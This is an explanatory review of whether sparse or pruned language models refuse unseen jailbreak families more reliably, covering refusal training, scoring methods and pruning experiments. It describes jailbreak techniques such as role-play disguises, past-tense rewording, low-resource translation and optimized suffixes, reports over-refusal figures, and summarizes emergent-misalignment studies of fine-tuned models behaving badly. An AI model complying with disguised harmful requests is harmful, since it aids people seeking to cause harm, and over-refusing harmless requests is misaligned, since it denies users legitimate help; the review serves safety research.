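# Does sparsity make refusal behaviour generalize to unseen attacks?

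## The question, and what would count as a test

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A language model that has only learned to predict text will try to continue almost any prompt, so developers add refusal in a later stage of training. This training works well on requests similar to those it covered, but less well on disguised requests. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

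One suspected cause is spare capacity. A network with billions of weights (adjustable numbers) has ample room to fit incidental patterns in its safety data, and a simpler or sparser network has less. If so, sparser models should refuse new attacks more reliably. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) proposed this for chat models they had pruned by setting some weights to zero. They argued that pruning acts as a regularizer, meaning that it keeps a model from fitting the peculiarities of its training data too closely.

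### How developers train refusal, and where it fails

Most recipes for training refusal have two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, then adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. The second stage, preference optimization, uses two responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such pairs from a model's own replies in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). The better response was the model's reply to the plain request, and the worse was its reply to the same request inside a jailbreak.

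*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measured the effect of each stage. One of its starting points was Olmo-3-7B, an open model that already had some safety training and complied with 21.5% of a multilingual set of harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning lowered that rate to 4.3%, and DPO lowered it further to 2.9%. But the model's refusal rate on harmless requests worded almost the same as the harmful ones rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO lowered it only to 19.8%.

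A model with refusal training will normally decline to tell a user how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away. The user can disguise the request by asking the model to play a retired burglar in a crime novel who explains to his apprentice how he would get into the house next door. The information is the same, yet many models have answered disguised requests like this after refusing the direct version.

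Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave two reasons for such failures. The first is that models are trained to be both helpful and safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The second, which they called mismatched generalization, is that a model learns its abilities from vast and varied text, so those abilities extend to inputs that safety training never reached. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety data are comparatively scarce, so models are likely to overfit to their patterns. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described a related weakness in OpenAI's refusal training. It had taught models to judge the intent a prompt displays, so a model could refuse a blunt request but answer a neutral one for the same information.

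A training set of plain harmful questions is consistent with more than one policy. A model could learn to refuse when the answer would help someone do harm, or to refuse when a direct question mentions break-ins. The second policy relies on an incidental cue, a feature that goes with harmfulness in the training data but not in general. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, asks which policy a model learns by default when several reach a similar training loss. Developers cannot train on every context a model will meet, so they cannot remove the ambiguity with more data alone.

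Developers can fix gaps in refusal training one attack at a time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that refusal training had missed requests reworded in the past tense, and that adding examples of them to the fine-tuning data made a defence feasible. That defence covers an attack developers already know. Unseen attacks, which are jailbreaks from a family absent from the safety training, are harder to defend against. A family, or attack distribution, is a set of jailbreaks made in the same way, such as role-play framings or suffixes found by an optimization program.

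### The hypothesis

Let R_A be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses under attack family A, which its safety training covered. Let R_B be the share it refuses under family B, which the training did not cover, and let C be its general ability. Take a dense model D, in which no parameters have been removed and all are used on every input, and a sparser model S, such that

R_A(S) = R_A(D) and C(S) = C(D).

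The hypothesis is that R_B(S) > R_B(D), with no rise in refusals of harmless requests. The equalities rule out two other explanations for a higher R_B(S). Without the first, S might have learned to refuse more requests of every kind, and without the second, it might be too impaired to answer anything.

### Four things called sparsity

Sparsity most commonly means weight sparsity, the share of a model's parameters that are zero. Pruning a seven-billion-parameter model to 20% sparsity sets 1.4 billion parameters to zero, and those parameters stay at zero for every input.

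A mixture of experts is sparse in another way. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of them. With 64 experts and four chosen per token, the model uses a sixteenth of its expert parameters on each token. The parameters can all be nonzero, and the next token may go through different experts.

People also call refusal sparse when it depends on a small part of the network. From here on, "concentrated refusal" means refusal of this kind, and "distributed refusal" means refusal that survives the loss of any small part. Lastly, the word can describe a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect harmful requests. A probe that uses five features rather than five thousand is sparse, whether or not the model is.

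Weight sparsity and concentrated refusal are different properties, as a toy example shows. Suppose a network has ten inputs and ten hidden units, and each unit outputs 1 on a harmful request and 0 otherwise. The network refuses when a weighted sum of these outputs exceeds 0.5. In the dense version, all 100 input weights are non-zero, but refusal is concentrated in unit 1, which has weight 1 in the sum while the other nine have weight 0.01 each. A harmful request gives a sum of 1.09, so the network refuses. Deleting unit 1 lowers the sum to 0.09, and the network no longer refuses, even though the other 90 input weights are still non-zero. In the pruned version, 80 of the 100 input weights are zero, so each unit has only two non-zero input weights. Refusal is nevertheless distributed across all ten units, which have weight 0.1 each in the sum. A harmful request gives a sum of 1.0, which stays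 above the threshold after the loss of any four units.

All four differ from the other technical senses of simplicity. A small model has few parameters, but all of them may be in use. A low-norm model has small weights, but they need not be zero. A low-rank weight matrix has few linearly independent rows, so it is the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix of ones has rank one and no zeros, while the identity matrix has full rank and is nearly all zeros. Evidence that small or low-rank models refuse more robustly would therefore neither support nor undermine the sparsity hypothesis.

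### The ideal test

A clean experiment would start from a base model without safety training, so that the experimenters know which attacks the model has seen. They would make a dense and a sparse version, train both to refuse on family A, check on fresh prompts that R_A is equal, and then attack both with family B. Everything else should stay fixed. Yuan and colleagues built a similarly controlled pair for a different question, using the same architecture, pretraining data and recipe except for the style of safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5, but those differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause.

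Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, came close to this design by applying a sparse defence to dense models. The defence leaves the weights unchanged and rescales the output of selected attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. They trained it on plain harmful requests, hand-written jailbreaks and optimized suffixes, then tested it on nine kinds of attack, six of which were not in the training data. With 30 training examples, five models rejected an average of 96.58% of attacks when the defence rescaled 20% of the heads, and 92.26% when it rescaled all of them. The models answered harmless prompts about equally often in both cases. Greater sparsity did not always help, since across several training-set sizes the rejection rate was 81.70% with 1% of the heads rescaled and 98.11% with 20%.

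This mildly supports a related hypothesis, since the sparsity was in the intervention. The averages also combine seen and unseen attacks. Five of the six new attacks use optimization to search for strings of tokens, as one of the training attacks does. Only the sixth, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, is very different from the training data. The five models also started with whatever refusal training their developers had given them.

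The same experiment shows why over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, needs its own measurement. After ordinary fine-tuning on the 30 examples, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 98.68% of attacks and would rank near the top on attack results alone. But it answered only 4.4% of harmless prompts, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell to 24.15%, about the score expected from guessing. A good over-refusal test uses harmless requests that look harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues made theirs by replacing the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so even carefully made prompts of this kind may overstate over-refusal.

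Pruning damages a model, and a damaged model can seem safe because it cannot answer. The models therefore need to be matched on ability, which is difficult because some abilities fail before others. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in seven ways, including pruning, and tracked which abilities failed first. Under compression, writing out a short answer was about 1.4 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, and putting it in a fixed data format was 2.1 times as fragile. Two models with equal multiple-choice scores may therefore differ in their ability to write anything useful. The models also lost facts with rare answers before those with common ones, which matters if a harmful request depends on an obscure detail. The order did not hold for long-form tasks, so it is safest to match the models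 directly on long, harmless instructions of similar difficulty.

A further control would be to prune a model whose refusals have already been trained away. Since there would be hardly any refusal left to strengthen, a fall in useful harmful answers would mostly reflect lost ability. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used such a model, Dolphin, to test how far jailbreaks degrade a model's answers.

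A test also needs enough prompts. Souly and colleagues calculated that their 313 prompts are enough to estimate a single model's average score to within about 5 percentage points, at 90% confidence and in the worst case. The margin for the difference between two independently measured models is about 6.5 points. With ten prompts, the number Hasan and colleagues used in one of their tests, the margin for a single model is 26 points. More prompts don't reduce variation between runs, so a test also needs several random seeds. Wang and Bagci found that two runs of the same random damage at the same strength typically differed in accuracy by about 12 points. Comparing one pruned model with one dense model is therefore weak evidence, however many prompts the test uses.

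### Scoring the answers

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. When an attacker gets several tries, most studies count a request as answered if any try works. If the tries are independent and each works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). An attack that works 1% of the time therefore succeeds on about 60% of requests within 90 tries, so dense and sparse models must face the same number of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing results from different numbers of tries to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

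A test also needs a method for deciding whether a reply counts as an answer. The crudest method looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues used this method on attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language and measured a success rate of 96.0%, compared with 2.7% when a language model graded the content. Of the 50 replies they read, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

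StrongREJECT, the scoring method of Souly and colleagues, grades content explicitly. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

StrongREJECT scores gibberish 0, the same as a refusal. That is sensible for estimating danger, but it can mislead a test of the sparsity hypothesis. If pruning makes a model produce gibberish, phrase matching counts that output as successful attacks and the pruned model looks less safe, while StrongREJECT gives it 0 and the model looks safer. The model's refusal behaviour may not have changed in either case.

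Hasan and colleagues sorted replies into "Refused", "Incomplete" and "Correct", and counted the incomplete ones as successful jailbreaks. This keeps failed answers from being counted as safe behaviour. Reporting the three shares separately would be better still, because the hypothesis is only about refusals. Some replies would still be hard to classify. *MT-JailBench* (2026) shows that when a reply gives part of what the attacker wanted, measured success depends on the judge. Models with the newer OpenAI training may, by design, give a safe, general answer where an older model would have refused. Automatic judges also make mistakes on damaged text. In *UniComp* (2026), a study of compressed models, a classifier marked a garbled but genuine refusal as harmful. A person therefore needs to read a sample of the pruned model's replies.

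## What theory predicts about sparse rules and new attacks

Learning theory gives the sparsity hypothesis some support. If a model can represent fewer rules, fewer of them will fit the training data but fail on other data. A formal version of this argument comes from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that are trained on one kind of data and used on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and used for a new person. For refusal, the source domain is the mix of harmful and harmless requests used in safety training, including attack family A. The target domain, where the model is used, has attack family B in place of family A.

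### A bound on errors in a new domain

Let ε_S(h) be the share of source requests on which a rule h decides wrongly, and ε_T(h) the same share for target requests. Let H be the set of rules a model could learn. Ben-David and colleagues proved that every rule h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The divergence, d, compares how often two rules in H give different answers in each domain. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of rules, between the share of source requests and the share of target requests on which their answers differ. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. The rule that achieves it is the best joint rule, h*.

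The proof starts with target requests, where h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on the source. When two rules disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate on the source is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

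Removing rules from H leaves fewer pairs to compare, so d either falls or stays the same. But λ may rise, and can't fall, because the best joint rule must now come from a smaller set.

Suppose half of all requests are harmful, meaning that answering them would help someone do harm. In the training data, every harmful request is also a direct question about a crime, and no harmless request is. Family B recasts the harmful requests as fiction, so they are still harmful but are no longer direct questions. A model might learn to refuse requests whose answers would help someone do harm (the harm rule) or requests that ask directly about a crime (the phrasing rule).

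If H contains both rules, the rules agree on every source request but disagree on half of the target requests, so ½d is 0.5. The harm rule makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0. The bound therefore allows a target error of up to 0.5, which is the phrasing rule's error. If H contains only the harm rule, both terms are 0 and the bound guarantees correct decisions on family B. If H contains only the phrasing rule, d is again 0, but λ is 0.5 because that rule misses every disguised request.

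A limit on the number of cues does not separate these cases. Both rules use a single cue, so a one-cue limit keeps both and leaves ½d at 0.5. It also excludes the rule "refuse if either cue is present", which would make no mistakes in either domain. For networks, sparse ones are a subset of the dense ones with the same architecture, so restricting a model to them can only lower d and raise λ, but the theorem does not determine which changes more.

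The bound also gives no useful numbers for large networks. Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled requests by training a suitable classifier to tell source from target. But using this estimate adds an allowance for sampling error to the bound. The allowance grows with the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs to which its rules can assign "yes" and "no" in every combination. With a VC dimension of one billion and a million sample requests from each domain, the allowance is about 680. Cutting the VC dimension by a fifth lowers it to about 610, still far above 1, the highest possible error rate. Even where the bound is informative, a smaller bound on the sparse model's error does not mean that its actual error is smaller.

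### Cues that stay valid

The harm rule still works under the disguise because harm is what makes "refuse" the correct decision. A standard result in causal inference generalizes this. Suppose the correct label Y depends on a set of cues C through a fixed mechanism, so that P(Y | C), the probability of each label given those cues, is the same before and after a shift. A rule that predicts Y from C alone then stays as accurate for each value of C, even if the shift changes how often each value occurs or how other cues relate to Y. Its average accuracy can still change if difficult values become more common. A rule that uses cues outside C has no such guarantee, because their relation to Y can change or reverse.

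The past-tense rewordings that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried are a shift of this kind. These changed the tense of a request but not what an answer would let someone do, so a model that refused only because of the likely consequences would have responded the same way to both versions.

This result favours sparse rules that drop every cue outside C. But if an incidental cue and a causal one always occur together in the training data, a sparse rule can just as well keep the incidental cue and drop the causal one.

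A language model does not receive "what an answer would let someone do" as an input. It has to compute this from the words, which may take many weights, whereas detecting a direct question about a crime may take few. A rule that is sparse in concepts can therefore still require many weights. Pruning removes weights, so it could remove those used to judge harm and leave those used to detect direct questions about crimes.

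### Nudging every cue or deleting a few

For linear models it is possible to work out exactly when sparse weights help. (Hasan and colleagues also used one, in a simulated regression offered in support of pruning.) Let a model compute the score

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

from cues x and weights w, and refuse when the score is 0.5 or more. An attacker adds a change δᵢ to each cue, which changes the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ, and tries to lower it as far as possible.

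Suppose the attacker can move every cue by up to ε. The best attack moves each one by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score, so cue i costs the model ε|wᵢ|. The total loss is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

or ε times the L1 norm of w. Training that penalizes the L1 norm tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so this attack favours sparse weights.

Now suppose the attacker can move any cue, but the movements can total at most ε. Moving cue i by one unit can lower the score by |wᵢ|, so the best attack moves only the cue with the largest weight and lowers the score by ε times the size of that weight. To limit this drop, a model should have no large weights, which means spreading the score evenly over many cues. Mathematicians call the L1 norm and the largest-weight norm dual because limiting an attack by one norm makes its greatest possible damage proportional to the other norm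 of the weights.

The table compares three rules on the same harmful request, where reliable cues have the value 1. Incidental cues have the value 0, their average, because the disguise has removed whatever usually raises them. Deleting a cue sets it to 0.

| Rule | Score before attack | Score after every cue moves by 0.25 | Deletions that stop refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reliable cue, weight 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
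| The same cue plus 100 incidental cues, weight 0.02 each | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ten reliable cues, weight 0.1 each | 1 | 0.75 | 6 |

Each incidental cue looks negligible alone, but together they raise the L1 norm from 1 to 3. The small changes then lower the refusal score by 0.75 instead of 0.25, and the model answers the request. Pruning those cues would restore refusal, as the sparsity hypothesis predicts.

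The ten-cue rule complicates the argument because it uses ten times as many cues as the single-cue rule but withstands small changes equally well, since its L1 norm is also 1. It also keeps refusing after five deletions, when its score is exactly 0.5, while the single-cue rule fails after one. In this example, removing weight from unreliable cues helps, but concentrating the remaining weight on fewer reliable cues does not.

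Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 0%. Their defence rewrote each image as a sum of wavelets, which are small localized patterns, and kept only the largest 2% of the coefficients. With this defence, the attacks they tried lowered accuracy by only 1 to 4%. The defence makes the input sparse but leaves the weights dense. It works because a few wavelets are enough to describe a handwritten digit, so most of what it discards is the attacker's noise.

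The opposite case, in which an attacker makes large changes to a few features, is common in spam and malware. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) builds on an earlier proof about support vector machines, classifiers that look for a boundary with a wide margin on either side. The proof shows that training against worst-case changes to the data is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, where the right penalty is the dual of the attacker's budget. If the attacker changes few features, the penalty should therefore apply to the largest weight.

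The tests covered spam, with 200 words as features, and malicious PDF files, with counts of 114 keywords as features. The simulated attacker knew the classifier perfectly. It could add or remove words in spam, but could only add keywords to PDFs, since removing them might break the file. In both tests, the classifier trained with a penalty on its largest weight was the most secure, and its performance fell most gradually as the attacker changed more features.

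Such a classifier has few zero weights, which makes it slow and hard to interpret. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed an "octagonal" regularizer, a penalty that mixes the two norms:

(1 − ρ) × (L1 norm of w) + ρ × (largest weight).

Raising ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the classifier less sparse but more secure. The octagonal classifier had far more zero weights than the one with the pure largest-weight penalty and kept a reasonable level of security. The study did not include the attack that most favours sparsity, a small change of fixed size to every feature. The closest attack in the study, used in a test on handwritten digits, limited the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered images. The standard classifier and one that mixes the L1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights did better against that attack.

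In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016) discussed the same problem in feature selection, where developers choose a small set of inputs before training. A spam filter with a smaller dictionary may be just as accurate on ordinary email, but a spammer may need to change fewer words to evade it. They proposed choosing features to maximize a weighted sum of accuracy and security, measuring security as the average number of changes an attacker needs. A small feature set chosen this way can be fairly secure, but ordinary pruning does not include a security term.

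Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, designed a training method for classifiers that may lose features at test time. It chooses the weights that minimize the loss when each training example is missing the K features that contribute most to its correct answer. In an artificial test with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest, they deleted that feature from a growing share of test examples. The error of a standard support vector machine rose steadily, while their method's error stayed roughly constant.

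The method also did better on handwritten digits with up to 150 of their 784 pixels missing. On one spam collection, it beat the standard classifier even when no words were missing, possibly because the standard classifier overfit the small training set of 50 emails. On another, it did better with up to 20 words deleted, but with more deleted, neither method did better than guessing the more common class. These are weaker tests of unseen attacks than they may appear. In the digit tests, the deletions were random, and Globerson and Roweis tuned K on held-out images with the same number of missing pixels as the test images.

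### Choosing between identical cues

When several cues carry the same information, a sparse rule keeps some and drops the others. In *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved that this prevents sparse learning algorithms from being uniformly stable. An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing any one of its n training examples changes its loss on any input by at most a small amount β. For a useful guarantee, β should shrink towards zero as n grows. In regression with a penalty on squared weights, β shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

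In the proof, an algorithm is sparse if, whenever two features are identical throughout the training data, at least one of its best solutions gives one of them zero weight. This is a weak definition, and Lasso (regression with an L1 penalty) meets it. *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Xu, 2009) gives the full argument, and a case with two cues illustrates the main idea.

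Suppose cues u and v are identical in all n training requests, and the algorithm puts a weight of 1 on one of them and 0 on the other. Both choices fit the data equally well, so suppose it chooses v. If a new request has u = 0, v = 1 and a correct score of 0, the model gives it a score of 1, an error of 1. If we add this request to the training data and train again, the algorithm switches to u, because u fits the new request perfectly and the old ones as well as v did. The error on the new request falls to 0. Adding one example therefore changes the error on that request by 1, however large n is.

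An algorithm that penalizes squared weights would give u and v about half the weight each. The algorithm is stable, since one more example among many would hardly change its answer, but its error on the new request would still be about 0.5.

The theorem covers changes to the training data, not changes that an attacker makes to a request after training, so it does not prove that sparse models are easier to jailbreak. Lasso is even robust in another sense. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed that it is equivalent to minimizing the worst-case error when a bounded disturbance affects each feature. Lacking uniform stability need not reduce ordinary accuracy either. Xu quotes a comparison on five standard data sets in which the error of a linear support vector machine with an L1 penalty was always within two percentage points of the standard version's.

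For refusal, the theorem implies that a small difference in safety data can determine which of several interchangeable cues a sparse model uses. An attack that removes cue v but leaves cue u breaks only models that rely on v, so two sparse models with almost the same training could give opposite results on the same unseen attack.

Cues in real data are rarely identical, but close substitutes raise a similar problem. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) gives an example with two informative features, each of which has a near-copy, so four pairs of features make equally reasonable sparse models. The paper suggests that a method should output all four, but a developer who prunes a chat model gets only one.

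### The simplest rule may be the wrong one

Even if training reliably found the simplest rule that fits the data, that rule might depend on a surface cue. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple rules first, and sometimes to learn nothing else. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles so that either half was enough to predict the label. Networks trained on the combined images used only the digits. Scrambling which digit went with which label reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling the photographs made almost no difference.

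The digit was a reliable cue until the data changed. Detecting phrases is likewise simpler than judging consequences, at least for a network trained from scratch, so a stronger preference for simplicity could make refusal more superficial.

*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* conjectures that a model learns a policy more easily if it already has mechanisms that the policy can reuse. A pretrained language model may already have a concept of harm, in which case learning to "refuse harmful requests" could require a smaller change than learning a list of forbidden phrasings. Simplicity would then help refusal generalize. The agenda reports no experiments on this, but research on harmful fine-tuning has produced some relevant evidence.

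That research concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced it with new data sets in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had used 32 billion. They also induced it with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix. This change is simple but not necessarily sparse.

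The same group then asked why a model trained only on bad medical advice doesn't simply learn to give bad medical advice. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that it can, but only if training also penalizes changes to its behaviour on other subjects. Models trained with this penalty gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. In a discussion of the work, Soligo explained that "domains" means subject categories, so misaligned answers to non-medical questions count as broad even if every training example was about something like recommending the wrong vitamin.

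*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared narrow and broad solutions. It found that the broad one was more efficient, reaching a low training loss with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable when those weights were disturbed. One reader of the earlier report suggested that this is because a narrow solution has to detect whether a question is medical and is penalized heavily in training whenever the detector misfires, while a model that always misbehaves needs no detector. This is a guess, but it fits the finding.

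These experiments support one part of the case for simplicity, because the easier solution was also the more general one. Refusal might spread from trained attacks to new ones in the same way, since a model that refuses all harmful requests does not need to recognize each disguise. But the behaviour that spread in these experiments was bad, and the mechanism does not depend on whether a behaviour is desirable. Refusal could also spread too far, because "refuse anything about break-ins" is a simpler rule than one that separates burglars from worried homeowners. The experiments also concern the size of a weight change, so they do not show whether setting weights to zero would have a similar effect.

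### When the attacker moves last

The theory so far mostly treats the new data as given, but someone attacking a chat model can study it before choosing what to send. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an attacker breaks the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. Domain adaptation relaxes that assumption, but it still treats the target distribution as fixed and relies on a sample from it to estimate its divergence from the training distribution.

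The inequality of Ben-David and colleagues holds for any target the attacker picks. But a developer cannot estimate the divergence for a target that does not yet exist, and the attacker can choose one on which the model does badly. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of the requests in family B. If the attacker can find the remaining 0.1% and send only those, the model's error on the requests it receives is 100%. Making the model sparser would help against this attacker only if it removed those failures or made them harder to find.

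The causal argument fails at a different point, because it assumes that the model detects the causal cues correctly. A spammer who writes "che@p" instead of "cheap" changes the cue the filter uses, but the email is still spam. Similarly, a jailbreak can disrupt the computation that detects harm without changing how harmful the request is. The correct decision still depends on harm in the same way, but the model's estimate of harm no longer reliably predicts that decision.

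The linear results cover an attacker who knows the weights, but only one who keeps to a known budget. Training against K deletions gives no guarantee against small changes to every cue, and a small L1 norm gives little protection against deletions, so an attacker who has seen the model can use whichever works. Demontis and colleagues note a more natural limit on spammers, who can't obfuscate an email so much that it becomes unreadable and stops working as spam. Similarly, a jailbreak must still obtain the harmful answer. But rewording a request can change nearly all of its surface cues at once and still obtain that answer, so no small ε or K describes what the attacker can do.

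## Pruned image and text classifiers under shifted data

Theory does not settle whether sparser networks generalize better to new data, so researchers have to test it by experiment. Most experiments use image classifiers, which are small enough to prune and retrain hundreds of times. Image classifiers also allow something close to the ideal test, which takes a dense and a sparse network with the same architecture, training data and accuracy, and compares how they perform on data that neither was trained on.

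### Pruning a finished network and training a lottery ticket

The simplest way to make a sparse network is to train a dense one, set its smallest weights to zero, and then fine-tune it, which means training it a little more to recover lost accuracy. Zeroing the smallest weights leaves the others at their trained values, so the sparse network keeps most of what the dense one learned.

The lottery ticket procedure makes the sparse network learn the task again. Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019), in *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, followed these steps:

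1. Save a copy of the network's random starting weights, then train the network.
2. Prune the smallest weights, and record which ones remain. This record is the mask.
3. Rewind the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
4. Retrain the network while holding the pruned weights at zero, then return to step 2.

Frankle and Carbin's 2019 lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that can learn the task alone from their original starting weights. A subnetwork that matches the full network's accuracy is a "winning ticket". Desai and colleagues pruned 35% of the remaining weights in each round, so sparsity after n rounds was 1 − 0.65ⁿ, or 35% after one round, 88% after five and 99.98% after twenty.

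If sparsity helps by leaving a network too little capacity to fit incidental cues, a lottery ticket is a fairer test than a network pruned after training, because the ticket is sparse while it learns. Pruning after training comes too late to stop the dense network from fitting whatever cues it could.

### Corrupted images

The first results were unfavourable to sparsity. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) gradually pruned networks while training them to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Blur, noise and fog reduced the pruned networks' accuracy more than the dense networks', and the difference grew with sparsity.

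In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) put the largest of these losses at 40% and suspected that the pruning method caused them. They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and pruned each one with six methods to five sparsity levels between 50% and 95%. They repeated every combination five times and tested the resulting 750 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the test images.

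The two traditional methods, fine-tuning after pruning and gradual pruning during training, produced networks that were less robust than dense ones, especially at high sparsity. Two rewinding methods brought moderate gains on both clean and corrupted images. The largest gains on corrupted images came from two methods that never train the weights, but search a random network for weights whose removal improves accuracy.

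Returning to early weights cannot fully explain why rewinding helped. One rewinding method also helped even though it keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning-rate schedule, which makes the first updates large again. Perhaps a pruned network needs a full course of training to reach a different solution, and fine-tuning changes the weights too little.

Diffenderfer and colleagues also checked whether the gains were limited to the benchmark's 15 corruptions by adding wave patterns to the test images, one frequency at a time. At 80% sparsity, the methods that never train weights lowered the error at nearly every frequency, in some cases by 50 percentage points, while the traditional methods raised it by up to 10 points.

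Later work found less consistent gains. In *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization*, Jordao, de Araújo and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers before training, which gives a shorter dense network rather than one with many weights set to zero. They compared seven shortened networks with the full-length versions on corrupted images and on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The shortened networks did better in eight of the 14 comparisons, equally well in one and worse in five. Jordao and colleagues found no pattern in the five worse results. One network, missing 12 blocks of layers, gained 1.98 points on corrupted images but lost 1.95 points on the new photographs. A model could likewise improve against one unseen attack family and get worse against another, so a test of refusal needs to include several families.

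### New subject matter in text

Desai and colleagues studied a change of subject, using a classifier trained to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews in five categories: books, electronics, movies, CDs and home goods. They found a ticket in one category, retrained it on reviews from another, and compared it with a ticket found in that second category.

Tickets (pruned subnetworks) found on CD reviews did better in a new review category than tickets found in that category, even above 99% sparsity. Tickets from books and electronics did 3 to 5% worse. Accuracy in the new category stayed fairly stable up to 90% sparsity and then declined. Restarting the remaining weights from their saved values or from new random ones made little difference until sparsity reached about 96%, so below that level the transfer seems to have come from the mask itself, meaning the choice of which weights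 to keep.

When the product category stayed the same, lottery tickets (pruned subnetworks) for books, electronics and home goods beat the full network at sparsities up to about 90%. This is some evidence of the regularizing effect that the sparsity hypothesis depends on.

This is still a weak test of generalization, because each transferred ticket was trained on 20,000 labelled reviews from its new category before the test. For refusal, the equivalent would be choosing a mask using attack family A and then running safety training on family B, so B would no longer be unseen.

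### Small changes chosen by an attacker

Fog does not adapt to a network's weaknesses, but an attacker can. In a standard attack on an image classifier, a program uses the network's gradients to find a tiny change to the pixels that produces a wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, which looks for weights θ that minimize the average over training images of

max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε.

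Here f is the network, x an image, y its label and L the loss. Each training step searches for a change δ to the image that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered image correctly.

Networks tend to overfit during this training, becoming much more robust on training images than on new ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, tried to reduce the gap by training sparse networks. Their best method, Flying Bird+, regularly prunes small weights and restores connections where the gradient is largest. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10, where an attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the network classifies correctly.

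| Network | Best robust test accuracy | Robust test accuracy at end of training | Gap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.10% | 43.61% | 38.82 points |
| Flying Bird+, 80% sparsity | 51.70% | 47.51% | 23.89 points |
| Flying Bird+, 90% sparsity | 50.88% | 49.27% | 15.16 points |
| Small dense network, same size as a 90% sparse one | 46.81% | 45.48% | 13.86 points |

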